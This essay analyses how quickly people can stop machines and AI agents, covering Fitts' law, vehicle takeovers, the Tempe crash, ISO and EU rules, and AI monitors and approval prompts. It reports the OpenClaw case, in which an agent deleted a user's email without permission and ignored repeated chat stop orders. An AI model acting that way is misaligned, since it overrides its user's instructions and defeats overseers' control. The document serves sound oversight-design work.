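A stop control protects people only if the total stopping time is shorter than the time budget, which is the time between the start of a fault and the moment when a stop no longer prevents the harm. The hand gets whatever the other stages leave over:

time left to move = time budget − reaction time − time the system takes to halt

With the cursor 300 pixels away, an operator needs 885 milliseconds on average to press the 18-pixel stop button and 512 to press the 78-pixel one. The operator can usually press either button in time if more than 885 milliseconds are left, but can press neither in time if fewer than 512 are left. Button size therefore matters only when the time left is between these two figures, a range of 373 milliseconds.

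How often a reaction time falls in the window where the button's size decides the outcome depends on how much reaction times vary. Suppose they follow a bell curve, every movement takes the average time, and the window is at the middle of the curve, where the button's size matters most. If the standard deviation is 0.1 seconds, as it might be for somebody waiting for a signal, the button's size decides 94 percent of cases. If it is 1 second, the size decides only 15 percent, and in another 43 percent the operator reacts too late for either button. Hand speed therefore matters most when the operator is alert and the deadline is short.

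### How far a machine travels during a delay

When a person is beside a machine, the time available to stop it depends on distance. The last column of the table uses a reach time of 0.3 seconds, about what Fukaya measured when people had to move a hand to the stop key.

| Machine | Speed | Distance per second of delay | Distance during a 0.3-second reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm in slow mode | 25 cm/s | 25 cm | 8 cm |
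| Faster robot arm | 1 m/s | 1 m | 30 cm |
| Car in a city | 45 mph | 20 m | 6 m |
| Car on a motorway | 120 km/h | 33 m | 10 m |

Hand speed can determine whether a person next to a robot stops it in time. In Fukaya's example of a runaway arm half a metre away, the person has half a second, which is enough only if their hand is already on the button. Reaching for the button takes almost half of the response time. But people in that experiment were expecting the robot to move, and a worker who isn't expecting it will spend a larger share of the time noticing the movement.

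### Taking over from an automated car

Some automated cars let the driver read or watch a film until the car signals the driver to take over, usually with a sound, a light or a vibration. Takeover time runs from that signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It includes reaction and movement time.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, nearly all of them done in driving simulators. The studies gave 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, report that these averages have a mean of 2.72 seconds and range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

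The slowest figure is a poor measure of how fast people can take over, because it comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown and so no reason to hurry. Drivers also slow down when they have only a little more time. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, drivers took an average of 2.07 seconds when they had 3 seconds to take over and 3.47 seconds when they had 11.

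Differences between drivers in the same situation matter more for safety than differences between experiments. For 28 conditions from three studies, Liang and colleagues report average response times from 1.88 to 4.33 seconds, with standard deviations from 0.80 to 1.84 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard deviation rises with the average, so anything that slows drivers on average probably also produces more very late responses.

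Researchers often give drivers a time budget of 7 seconds, counted from the request. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the slowest group in those 28 conditions, older drivers who had been reading, averaged 4.33 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail on the slow side, about 8 percent of them would take more than 7 seconds. For younger drivers who had been reading, the figure would be 5 percent. Some of these drivers could probably have been quicker, since the situation was not urgent. But the takeover time ends when the driver starts to steer or brake, and the car still has to get past the hazard.

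Moving the hands and feet seems to take up a small part of a driver's takeover time. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers needed to get their hands and feet ready hardly changed between situations, although total takeover times vary greatly. If the movement again takes about 0.3 seconds, it accounts for about a ninth of the average takeover.

Most of the conditions that speed up a takeover also seem to have little to do with hand speed. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner when they had no visual task, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only as a light or not at all. Drivers also took over sooner when they were not holding a device. Movement may play a part in that case, since a driver has to put a phone down before taking the wheel.

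A more recent analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, associates a takeover request with a 65 percent shorter takeover time. It links urgent requests to 37 percent longer times, whereas Zhang's team found faster takeovers in urgent situations. The difference between an urgent-sounding request and an urgent situation may explain part of this conflict.

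The newer analysis also links faster takeovers to harder braking and steering, more weaving within the lane and a moderate increase in crashes, so a short takeover time does not prove that the takeover was safe. Haste may cause some of those crashes, but dangerous situations could also produce both fast responses and crashes.

Drivers in real cars can be much quicker. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Drivers who test automated cars on public roads are supposed to be watching the road already, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

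### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car belonging to Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dark but lit road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The official account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. (NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

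| Time before impact (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian, 350 feet ahead, and the system takes her for a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, 243 feet from the point of impact |
| 1.2 | The system recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back its brakes for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
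| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer, at 39 mph |
| 0.7 after impact | The operator brakes |

A driver going round a curve does not usually look far outside the lane, so NTSB investigators assumed that even an attentive driver might not have seen the pedestrian until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before the collision. The operator was looking down for 2.9 of those seconds. She then took about one second to notice the pedestrian, decide what to do and move the wheel.

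Uber had told its operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake. This rule shortens the movement, which is already the shortest stage, but does not help a person looking at a phone. If the operator had braked fully 0.3 seconds before the impact, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 33 mph instead of 39.

The rule was more useful for a driver who was watching the road. NTSB calculated that such a driver could have stopped in time by braking hard within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight. That figure appears to come from subtracting the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time before impact. But the driver had longer than that, because a car that brakes evenly to a stop travels only half as far as it would have in the same time without braking. The car needed about 22 of the remaining 74 metres to stop, which left the driver about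 2.6 seconds to start braking. A 0.3-second foot movement would have taken more than a tenth of that time.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator had taken control three seconds after the system signalled that it was switching itself off, close to the average in the takeover studies. If the system had given a similar warning when the radar first detected the pedestrian, and she had responded as quickly, she would have been in control 2.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to stop by either calculation. The system gave no such warning because it never classified the woman as a pedestrian and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. When it did detect the emergency, it waited for a second without alerting the operator, because its designers had programmed this delay to avoid braking for false alarms.

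The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor supervision of its operators contributed. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. Uber had cameras in the cars but rarely checked the recordings, and five months before the crash it had reduced the crew from two people to one.

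The investigators describe this kind of inattention as typical of people who supervise automation. The less often a system fails, the worse people become at catching its failures. The operator had completed that route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. An overseer whose AI agent has worked well for months faces a similar risk of inattention.

### The stop message that did not stop the agent

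In the February 2026 OpenClaw case, the overseer was paying attention and had a control in her hand, but the control did not work. OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computer and instruct through a chat application. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was running it on a Mac mini. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that she asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to, and that it started deleting anyway.

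Yue saw this on her phone. Willison (2026), a software developer who reproduced her post on his blog, describes a screenshot of the chat in which the agent's commands appear between Yue's messages. One command carries a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what was going on. She twice ordered the agent to stop, in different words, but it carried on. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* quotes her as saying she ran to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". She stopped the agent there by shutting down its processes.

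By the measures in Fitts' law, the phone was an excellent stop control, because it was already in her hand and the send button was a few centimetres from her thumb. But a chat message is a request, and it works only if the agent reads and obeys it. Shutting down the processes on the computer does not depend on the agent's cooperation. That worked, but she had to run to the computer to do it, and changing the size of the phone's button would not have shortened the run.

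Suppose reaching the computer and shutting down the agent takes ten seconds, while a working stop button on the phone would have taken one. The harm from the delay depends on how the agent deletes email. The rates below are invented for illustration, except the batch size of 20, which matches the limit in one search command in Yue's screenshot.

| How the agent deletes | Deleted in 1 s | Deleted in 10 s | Spared by a press 0.373 s sooner |
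|---|---|---|---|
| One email per second | 1 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 20 emails every two seconds | 10 | 100 | 4 |
| A script that deletes 50 per second | 50 | 500 | 19 |
| One command for the whole inbox | All | All | None, once the command has gone |

In the first three rows, each second of delay adds the same amount of harm, so a faster press always prevents some. Replacing the small stop button with the large one saves 0.373 seconds, and a stop control that works from the phone saves nine seconds. In the last row, the harm happens all at once, so a press prevents it only if it comes before the command.

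The time budget also depends on whether anyone can undo the action. Many mail services keep deleted messages in a trash folder for some weeks, so an owner who notices in that time can restore them. If the agent also empties the trash, or sends an email to a customer, the owner cannot undo it afterward.

### Agents that work for a long time unattended

Yue was watching when the deletions began, but people who use agents for longer jobs often aren't watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest turns, one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

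People change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent may act without asking | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | about 5% | about 9% |

(For the first row, new users have had fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users about 750. For the second, new users have had around 10.)

Anthropic argues that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. On this view, oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* uses the same figures to stress that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both readings fit the figures, since the interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but experienced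 users still let 91 percent of turns run without interruption.

The interruption rate is also a poor measure of how well people catch faults, because nobody counted the faults that users missed. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they set harder tasks. Most interruptions were not emergencies. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent), and another 17 percent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

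During a long turn, the wait until somebody looks at the screen is much longer than the hand movement. If an overseer checks on an agent every five minutes and a fault can begin at any time, the fault runs for an average of two and a half minutes before the overseer could notice it. The 373 milliseconds saved by a larger button are about 0.25% of that time. If the overseer returns only at the end of a 45-minute turn, the average wait is over 22 minutes.

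Most of what agents do in that time is harmless or reversible. In a sample of almost a million actions by customers' agents built on Anthropic's models, 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Anthropic had its own model judge this, and could not always tell real work from tests. If an agent takes one action every two seconds and 0.8 percent of them are irreversible, an irreversible action occurs every 250 seconds on average. Pressing the button 0.373 seconds sooner would then prevent one in about 1 of every 670 stops, and noticing the fault ten seconds sooner would prevent one in about 1 of every 25. An agent that has gone wrong may take irreversible actions much more often. Both changes would then be more valuable, but the ratio of their benefits would stay almost the same unless irreversible actions came only seconds apart.

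### Approval without a deadline

An agent that asks permission before each action waits for an answer, so the overseer can think for as long as they like. If slow hands were the main weakness of human control, this arrangement should work well.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that after many approval prompts, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which it calls approval fatigue. Users accepted 93 percent of prompts at that time, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97 percent. A high rate does not by itself prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably safe.

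In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them its purpose. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5 percent among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

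The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not hurt their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also ran the study to support replacing these prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Even so, testers would have to be far more careful to turn 13.6 percent into reliable oversight, and none of them failed for lack of time.

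Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its requests to carry out a single action. Some of the rejected plans must have been matters of taste rather than danger, but the difference shows that people read what they approve when there is less of it and it matters to their work.

### What is a faster press worth?

One can combine attention, hand speed and the control itself in a single calculation:

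P(harm prevented) = P(noticed in time) × P(pressed in time, if noticed) × P(control works)

Suppose an overseer notices one fault in five, with half a second left to move each time. According to Wobbrock and colleagues' formula, an overseer moving that fast misses the small stop button 53 percent of the time and the large one 0.6 percent of the time. They would therefore prevent about 9 percent of the harm with the small button and 20 percent with the large one. Noticing twice as many faults but keeping the small button would prevent 19 percent, about the same as switching to the large button.

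The best reason to care about hand speed is that enlarging a stop button is easy and helps on every press, whereas nobody has found an easy way to keep people attentive to a machine that seldom fails. A larger button also helps most when the operator notices a problem late, because that operator has the least time left to act.

The larger button's advantage nearly disappears with 900 milliseconds left, because the overseer then misses even the small button only about 1 percent of the time. Noticing twice as many faults still doubles the number of successful stops. If the control does not work, as with Yue's messages, the last factor is zero and the other two make no difference.

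For a worker beside a robot, the evidence supports treating the time needed to reach the stop control as a serious limit. The worker can have just half a second to stop the robot, and the reach can take most of the time left after reacting. In an automated car, a slow foot hardly matters unless the driver is watching. With software agents, pressing stop faster can prevent a few actions, but the larger losses come from faults that nobody notices and stop commands that the agent can ignore.

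### The stop button in EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article sets no time limit for the press or the halt, and no requirements for the button's size or distance.

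The law requires that people can oversee the system effectively, with measures suited to its risks and autonomy. A button that nobody could reach in time to prevent harm would be hard to defend under that wording, as would a chat message that the system can ignore. The same article requires that overseers can monitor the system for faults and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. However, giving overseers the means to monitor the system does not ensure that they pay attention to it.

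The duty does not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. An agent that only tidies its owner's email would not normally count as high-risk, so the duty would not have covered Yue's agent.

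## Which designs make a stop control easier to hit in time?

The AI Act leaves the size, position and type of a stop control to the system's designer. The designer can shorten any stage of the total stopping time, or slow the system down to give the operator more time to act.

### Shortening the movement

The table starts from the small stop button, 18 pixels wide and 300 pixels from the cursor, and changes one thing at a time. The first four rows use the mouse constants from the blur experiment, and the last row uses the constants for the Delft cockpit keypad.

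| Design | What changes in Fitts' law | Movement time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Small button | – | 885 |
| Same button, 150 pixels away | A halves | 701 |
| 78-pixel button | W grows | 512 |
| Small button at the screen edge | W grows, because overshooting is harmless | about 395 |
| Key 16 mm wide, finger 10 cm away | No cursor; different A, W, a and b | about 600 |

When a control has neighbours, making it too large can slow people down. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Mistouch Design and Usability Evaluation of Aircraft Human-Machine Interaction Touch Interface*, had 15 pilots type 11-digit numbers on a touchscreen in a moving cockpit simulator. The pilots took 5.97 seconds with keys 14 millimetres wide, 4.97 seconds with 18-millimetre keys and 5.54 seconds with 24-millimetre keys. The largest keys were probably slower because they were farther apart. A single stop button doesn't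 have this problem. For an operator with blurred vision, the enlargement formula gives the extra width needed.

A stop button at the edge of the screen is easier to hit because the cursor stops there even if the hand keeps moving. If an operator can overshoot by 150 pixels without harm, an 18-pixel button acts like one 168 pixels wide, with its centre 375 pixels away. Fitts' law then gives a difficulty of 1.69 bits and a predicted time of 395 milliseconds, though real times for such an easy target would probably be longer. A corner is better still because it stops the cursor in two directions. PyAutoGUI, a programming library that lets software control the mouse, uses corners as a safeguard. Pushing the cursor into a corner of the screen normally ends the program, and an operator can do this even after losing sight of the cursor. The benefit disappears if there is a gap between the button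 and the edge, if a second monitor lets the cursor through, or if the operator uses a touchscreen, which has no cursor to stop.

A fixed key also removes the search for the cursor, so it suits people who have tunnel vision or see the screen as blurred. By the calculation above, the key is faster than the small button but slower than the large one, and an operator whose hand is on the mouse has farther to reach. A keyboard shortcut can fail if it works only while one window is active. A dedicated key that works in every window avoids this.

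A foot pedal leaves the hands free, and an operator can find it by feel, but there are few good figures for how quickly people can press one. Kroemer's 1971 review of research on foot controls describes an experiment in which 15 people pressed various pedals as often as possible for three minutes. The experimenters did not fully report the foot's starting position, the pedal's resistance or its travel, so designers can't use the results to derive constants for a single emergency press.

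Keeping a hand on the control reduces A, the distance the hand must move, almost to zero. In Fukaya's experiment, this saved 328 milliseconds, nearly as much as replacing the small on-screen button with the large one. Keeping a hand there works in the dark, but it occupies the hand and becomes tiring. The control also needs enough resistance to bear the weight of a resting hand or foot without triggering.

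### Accidental stops

Making a control easier to press on purpose also makes it easier to press by accident. *Machine-cycling errors with foot switches in repetitive tasks* (Trump and Etherton, 1986) measured accidental presses among 64 experienced machine operators. Each spent nearly three hours stamping pieces of card on a harmless simulator, using a foot switch to start every stroke. At 14 random moments, simulated scrap blocked the tool, and the operator had to clear it before the next stroke.

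The operators pressed the pedal too soon 310 times, about once for every three blockages. The tool closed on a hand or finger 16 times. Errors rose with the pace of work above about 17.5 strokes a minute. Trump and Etherton think operators in a steady rhythm reach for a problem almost automatically while their foot keeps working the pedal.

Those pedals started a machine, so pressing one by accident was far more dangerous than accidentally pressing a stop pedal would be. The foot's habit is still a reason not to put a stop pedal beside one that the same foot works all day. If each needless stop loses an hour's work, operators will hesitate to press the control, and somebody may eventually cover or disconnect it.

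The best remedy for accidental presses is to make a stop easy to undo. If an AI agent saves its progress when it stops, an overseer who bumps the button loses only a few seconds, so the designer can make the button as large as the screen allows. This is harder with a furnace or a chemical process, where a sudden stop may ruin the batch.

### What the emergency-stop standard requires

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the main international standard for emergency stops on machinery. It has been under periodic review since October 2025. The table gives its main requirements, some as quoted in *ISO13850*, a guide by the Japanese switch maker IDEC.

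| Feature | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Action | A single human action starts the stop |
| Availability | The stop works at all times and overrides the machine's other functions, except protective ones such as releasing a trapped person |
| Colour | Red, on a yellow background where practicable |
| Label | The button and background should carry no text or symbols |
| Placement | At each operator station, unless a risk assessment shows it is unnecessary, and wherever else the assessment calls for one |
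| Height | Between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor for a hand-operated control |
| Reset | A deliberate human action, which must not itself restart the machine |

A stop control can take several shapes. According to Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* (2024), the 2006 edition named a mushroom-type button, while the 2015 edition allows any button that is easy to press with the palm. It also allows ropes, bars, handles and uncovered foot pedals. A rope along a conveyor belt shortens the reach for everybody who works beside the belt, because part of the rope is near each of them.

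IDEC argues that a label can make people hesitate, especially if they can't read the language, and that people should respond faster to the colours alone. It gives no measurements, but its claim is consistent with the experiment in which people aimed less accurately at targets marked STOP. An operator with blurred vision can probably recognise a red disc on yellow long after the letters become unreadable. The colours work as a signal only if designers use them for nothing else, and In Compliance magazine quotes an American electrical standard that reserves the combination for emergency stops.

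The standard requires designers to arrange the stop so that nobody has to consider its effects before using it. If pressing the button could drop a load or trap a colleague, the operator would have to think first and would react more slowly. The standard therefore lets the designer choose between cutting the power at once and braking under control before cutting it.

ISO also treats the emergency stop as an addition to guards and other safeguards, not a substitute for them, and EU law does the same. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which will apply from 20 January 2027 (Cristal Standards, 2025), requires emergency stops to be clearly visible and quick to reach (EUR-Lex). They must halt the danger as quickly as possible without creating another, but the regulation sets no limit in seconds.

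### Guards, covers and confirmation prompts

The rules on guards conflict. IDEC says that ISO 13850 did not permit a guard around an emergency stop until the 2015 edition, which allows one as a last resort, after designers have tried to prevent accidental presses by moving the button away from busy areas or changing its size or shape. Control Design's *Standards guide the use of e-stops* still tells readers to leave the buttons unguarded. *Designing with E-Stop Switches* (Torzillo and Scott, 2010) says that guards are compulsory in the semiconductor industry.

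A guard on a stop button helps prevent accidental halts, which can be very expensive in a chip factory. But people pressed unguarded buttons faster and failed less often in the New Jersey experiment, so a guard also measurably reduces safety. A low collar that blocks a passing elbow but leaves the front open to the palm is a reasonable compromise. A hinged cover is worse because the operator has to lift it before pressing the button.

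A confirmation prompt does the same on a screen. If the "Yes" button is 78 pixels wide and 300 pixels away, the second movement adds about 512 milliseconds, on top of the time needed to read the question. Requiring a long press instead of a tap also adds about half a second, which is more than the operator gains by switching from the small button to the large one. Yang and colleagues found that pilots held a key for 0.603 seconds on average when they meant a long press and 0.103 seconds for a tap.

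The system can stop at the first press and ask afterwards whether to resume, which protects against accidental presses without delaying a real stop. Ignoring a second tap that comes very soon after the first doesn't delay the stop either. Yang and colleagues ignored taps within 140 milliseconds of the previous one, enlarged the keys from 14 to 18 millimetres and made them change colour when touched. Together, these changes cut typing time by 12.5 percent and errors by 15.4 percent among eight other people. The larger keys may explain all of the time saved, since they had cut typing time by 17 percent in the earlier test.

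### Can a touchscreen button be an emergency stop?

A touchscreen button should not serve as a machine's required emergency stop, because the rules forbid it, three specialists at the industrial sensor maker Sick told Control Design. An emergency stop needs direct opening action, which means pressing the button forces the electrical contacts apart through rigid parts rather than a spring. The 2026 edition of IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear*, the standard for these devices, covers this mechanism and the latch that holds the button in. A touchscreen has no such contacts, and it stops working if it loses power or somebody reprograms it.

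Two other experts in the same article are less strict. A risk specialist at an engineering firm says that compliance may depend on reliability, visibility and ease of use. An IDEC employee says that a touchscreen can be an extra way to trigger the stop, as long as the machine also has a proper emergency stop. The IDEC employee's position fits the rules best and is the most useful, because an on-screen button may be closer to the operator's hand.

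ISO 13850 covers machinery, so it doesn't forbid an on-screen stop button for an AI agent that only handles files or email. But the reason behind the rule still applies to such an agent, because a stop should not depend on the software it has to stop, as Yue's chat messages did.

Even a physical stop button may not work when pressed. Torzillo and Scott describe buttons that come away from their contacts because of vibration or poor installation, and newer designs that halt the machine if this happens. An operator may also press the stop button on a detachable control box while the box is unplugged. One permitted solution is a button that lights up red only when it is active. IFA, a German workplace safety institute, warns in *Use of illumination to differentiate between active and inactive emergency stop devices* (2019) that a faulty light could lead someone to press an inactive button. It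 says that a fault in the light should trigger a stop, and that the light on a fixed button should be recognisable from up to 5 metres away. Someone with poor sight may need to be much closer.

### Stopping by letting go

With a dead-man's control, the operator doesn't have to reach for anything, because letting go stops the machine. The simple version can fail because a frightened person may grip harder instead of letting go. Tests have found both reactions, according to the American robot standard quoted in ManualsLib's *Operation of enabling switches*.

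The three-position enabling switch deals with both. IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?* explains that the switch is off when released, on when pressed lightly, and off again when squeezed hard. The robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position, though the switch does not start it. *Ergonomic Necessity of Three-position Enabling Switches in the Safety of Machinery*, by Fukui, Matsumoto and colleagues, adds that the switch stays off as a clenched hand relaxes through the middle position. Otherwise the robot could start again just as the operator began to recover from the fright.

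Robot teaching can last all day, so the light grip must not be tiring. *Development and its application of Three-Position Enabling Switch considering Safety in Ergonomics* (Miyauchi, Fukui and colleagues) describes switches that need about 3 newtons to hold, roughly the weight of a 300-gram object, and 15 or 25 newtons to squeeze to the off position. The button can rise by about a millimetre before the robot stops, so loosening the grip slightly doesn't interrupt the work. A 2006 standard limits the holding force to 10 newtons and requires the squeezing force to be at least twice the holding force.

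These switches suit an operator who sees poorly, because the operator doesn't have to find them. They also stop the robot if the operator faints and the hand opens. They do not remove reaction time, because the operator still has to notice the fault or be startled by it. The robot keeps running if the operator freezes with a steady grip or has taped the switch down. A tired operator whose grip wanders will cause needless stops, which makes taping the switch tempting. All three accounts of the switch come from IDEC, which sells it, and none gives data on how many accidents it prevents.

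An EU regulation requires remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set time. An AI agent could likewise pause unless its overseer confirms once a minute that they are still watching. If the overseer falls asleep at a random moment, the agent keeps running for 30 seconds on average, long enough for 15 actions if it takes one every two seconds. But an overseer can learn to confirm without looking, so the signal shows only that someone is there.

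### Spoken commands

An operator can say "stop" without a free hand or a clear view of the screen. The spoken command replaces the movement time with the time to say the word and the time the software takes to recognise it. It is faster than the large on-screen button only if these two times total less than 512 milliseconds. Even a slower command could help someone whose hands are full or who can't find the cursor.

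Noise, a muted microphone or slurred speech can defeat a spoken stop, and fear may change a person's voice enough that software trained on calm speakers misrecognizes the command. Someone nearby can also trigger it by saying "stop" in conversation. A system that halts at any loud "stop" will miss fewer real commands but halt needlessly more often. ISO 13850 defines an emergency stop device as manually operated, so on a machine a spoken command can only supplement that device. A spoken stop also gives little help to a tired operator, whose main delay comes before speaking.

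### Automatic stops

An automatic stop works without a person pressing a control. A light curtain halts a machine press when a hand breaks the beam, and a software monitor can check an agent's commands before they run. Automatic safeguards come first because, in the words of an American standard that the Sick specialists quote, an emergency stop "neither detects nor prevents exposure to a hazard".

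Having a person review what a good automatic monitor misses may add little protection. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. If they refused the same share of those that got past Claude Code's automatic check, the proportion of dangerous commands stopped would rise only from 89 to 90.5 percent. The gain would be smaller if people and the check tend to miss the same well-disguised commands. Automatic stops help tired or visually impaired operators most, because they don't depend on the operator.

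False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches 89 percent of those but also blocks 1 percent of harmless ones. It will make about 112 needless stops for each dangerous command it catches. If that is too many, designers may add a delay, as Uber did with its brakes, or raise the threshold, which makes the monitor miss more dangerous commands. A monitor also detects only the kinds of fault its designers equipped it to detect, so the manual stop has to remain.

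### Slower operation and approval

Slowing the system gives the operator more time to stop it, whatever the cause of the delay. Halving the American speed limit for a robot's slow mode would give a worker 20 centimetres from the arm an extra 0.8 seconds, more than twice what the larger on-screen button saves. When someone has to work on a machine with a guard removed, the EU regulation requires both reduced-risk conditions and controls that the operator must keep holding. The main danger of low speed is that people trust the machine too much, as did the volunteers who let a slow arm come within 1.3 centimetres.

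An AI agent needs to slow down only for actions that nobody can undo. If it takes one action every two seconds and 0.8 percent are irreversible, it takes about 14 irreversible actions an hour. Waiting ten seconds before each of those would add 144 seconds to an hour of work, or 4 percent. Waiting ten seconds before every action would make the work take six times as long. The delay is useful only if someone is already watching or an alert brings someone to the screen.

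Requiring approval removes the deadline, which helps an overseer who reads slowly or has to enlarge the text. To limit approval fatigue, an agent should ask only about actions with serious consequences. With the same figures, it would make 14 requests an hour instead of 1,800.

Approval also fails if the agent can act without it. Yue had told her agent to wait for permission, but nothing enforced the instruction. A separate program would enforce it if it held the agent's passwords and released them only after a person approved a specific command. The program should show that person the exact command, since the agent's own summary may leave out the dangerous part.

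### How to test an actual control

Fitts' law can't show how often an operator will be late, so a designer has to test the actual control. The procedure below is based on the strengths and gaps of the experiments described so far.

1. Recruit the people who will use the control, including the oldest, the least practised and those with the poorest sight. Install the real control where they will use it.
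2. Record when the fault starts, when the hand or cursor starts to move, when the press registers and when the system has actually halted. A single total would not reveal which stage to improve.
3. Compare layouts in announced trials, with half of the operators starting on each layout so that practice doesn't favour one of them.
4. Repeat the trials under the worst conditions the operators are likely to meet, such as glare, gloves, vibration, a second task or the last hour of a night shift. Test likely combinations too, because two impairments can cost more than the sum of their separate delays.
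5. Stage harmless faults without warning during ordinary work. Operators should know that tests take place, but not when.
6. Count accidental stops over many hours of normal use, along with the time each one costs.

Trump and Etherton offer a good model for the fifth step. They tested operators at the operators' own factory and paid them for output, as their employer did, so they had a normal reason to hurry. They kept video of the 30 seconds before and after each problem. Only the rate of almost five problems an hour is unsuitable for testing a stop control, because it would keep operators on the alert. One staged fault in several weeks is closer to a real emergency, and each person's first response is worth reporting separately.

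The test report should give the slowest responses as well as the average, and count the people who never pressed. Suppose 60 operators each face one unannounced fault with a limit of two seconds. Fifty-seven press after one second, two press after four seconds and one does not press at all. The average for those who pressed is 1.1 seconds, well under the limit, but 5 percent of the operators failed to stop the system in time. With only 60 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as one in eight, at 95 percent confidence. If that rate is too high, the organisation needs an automatic stop or a slower system as well as a better button.
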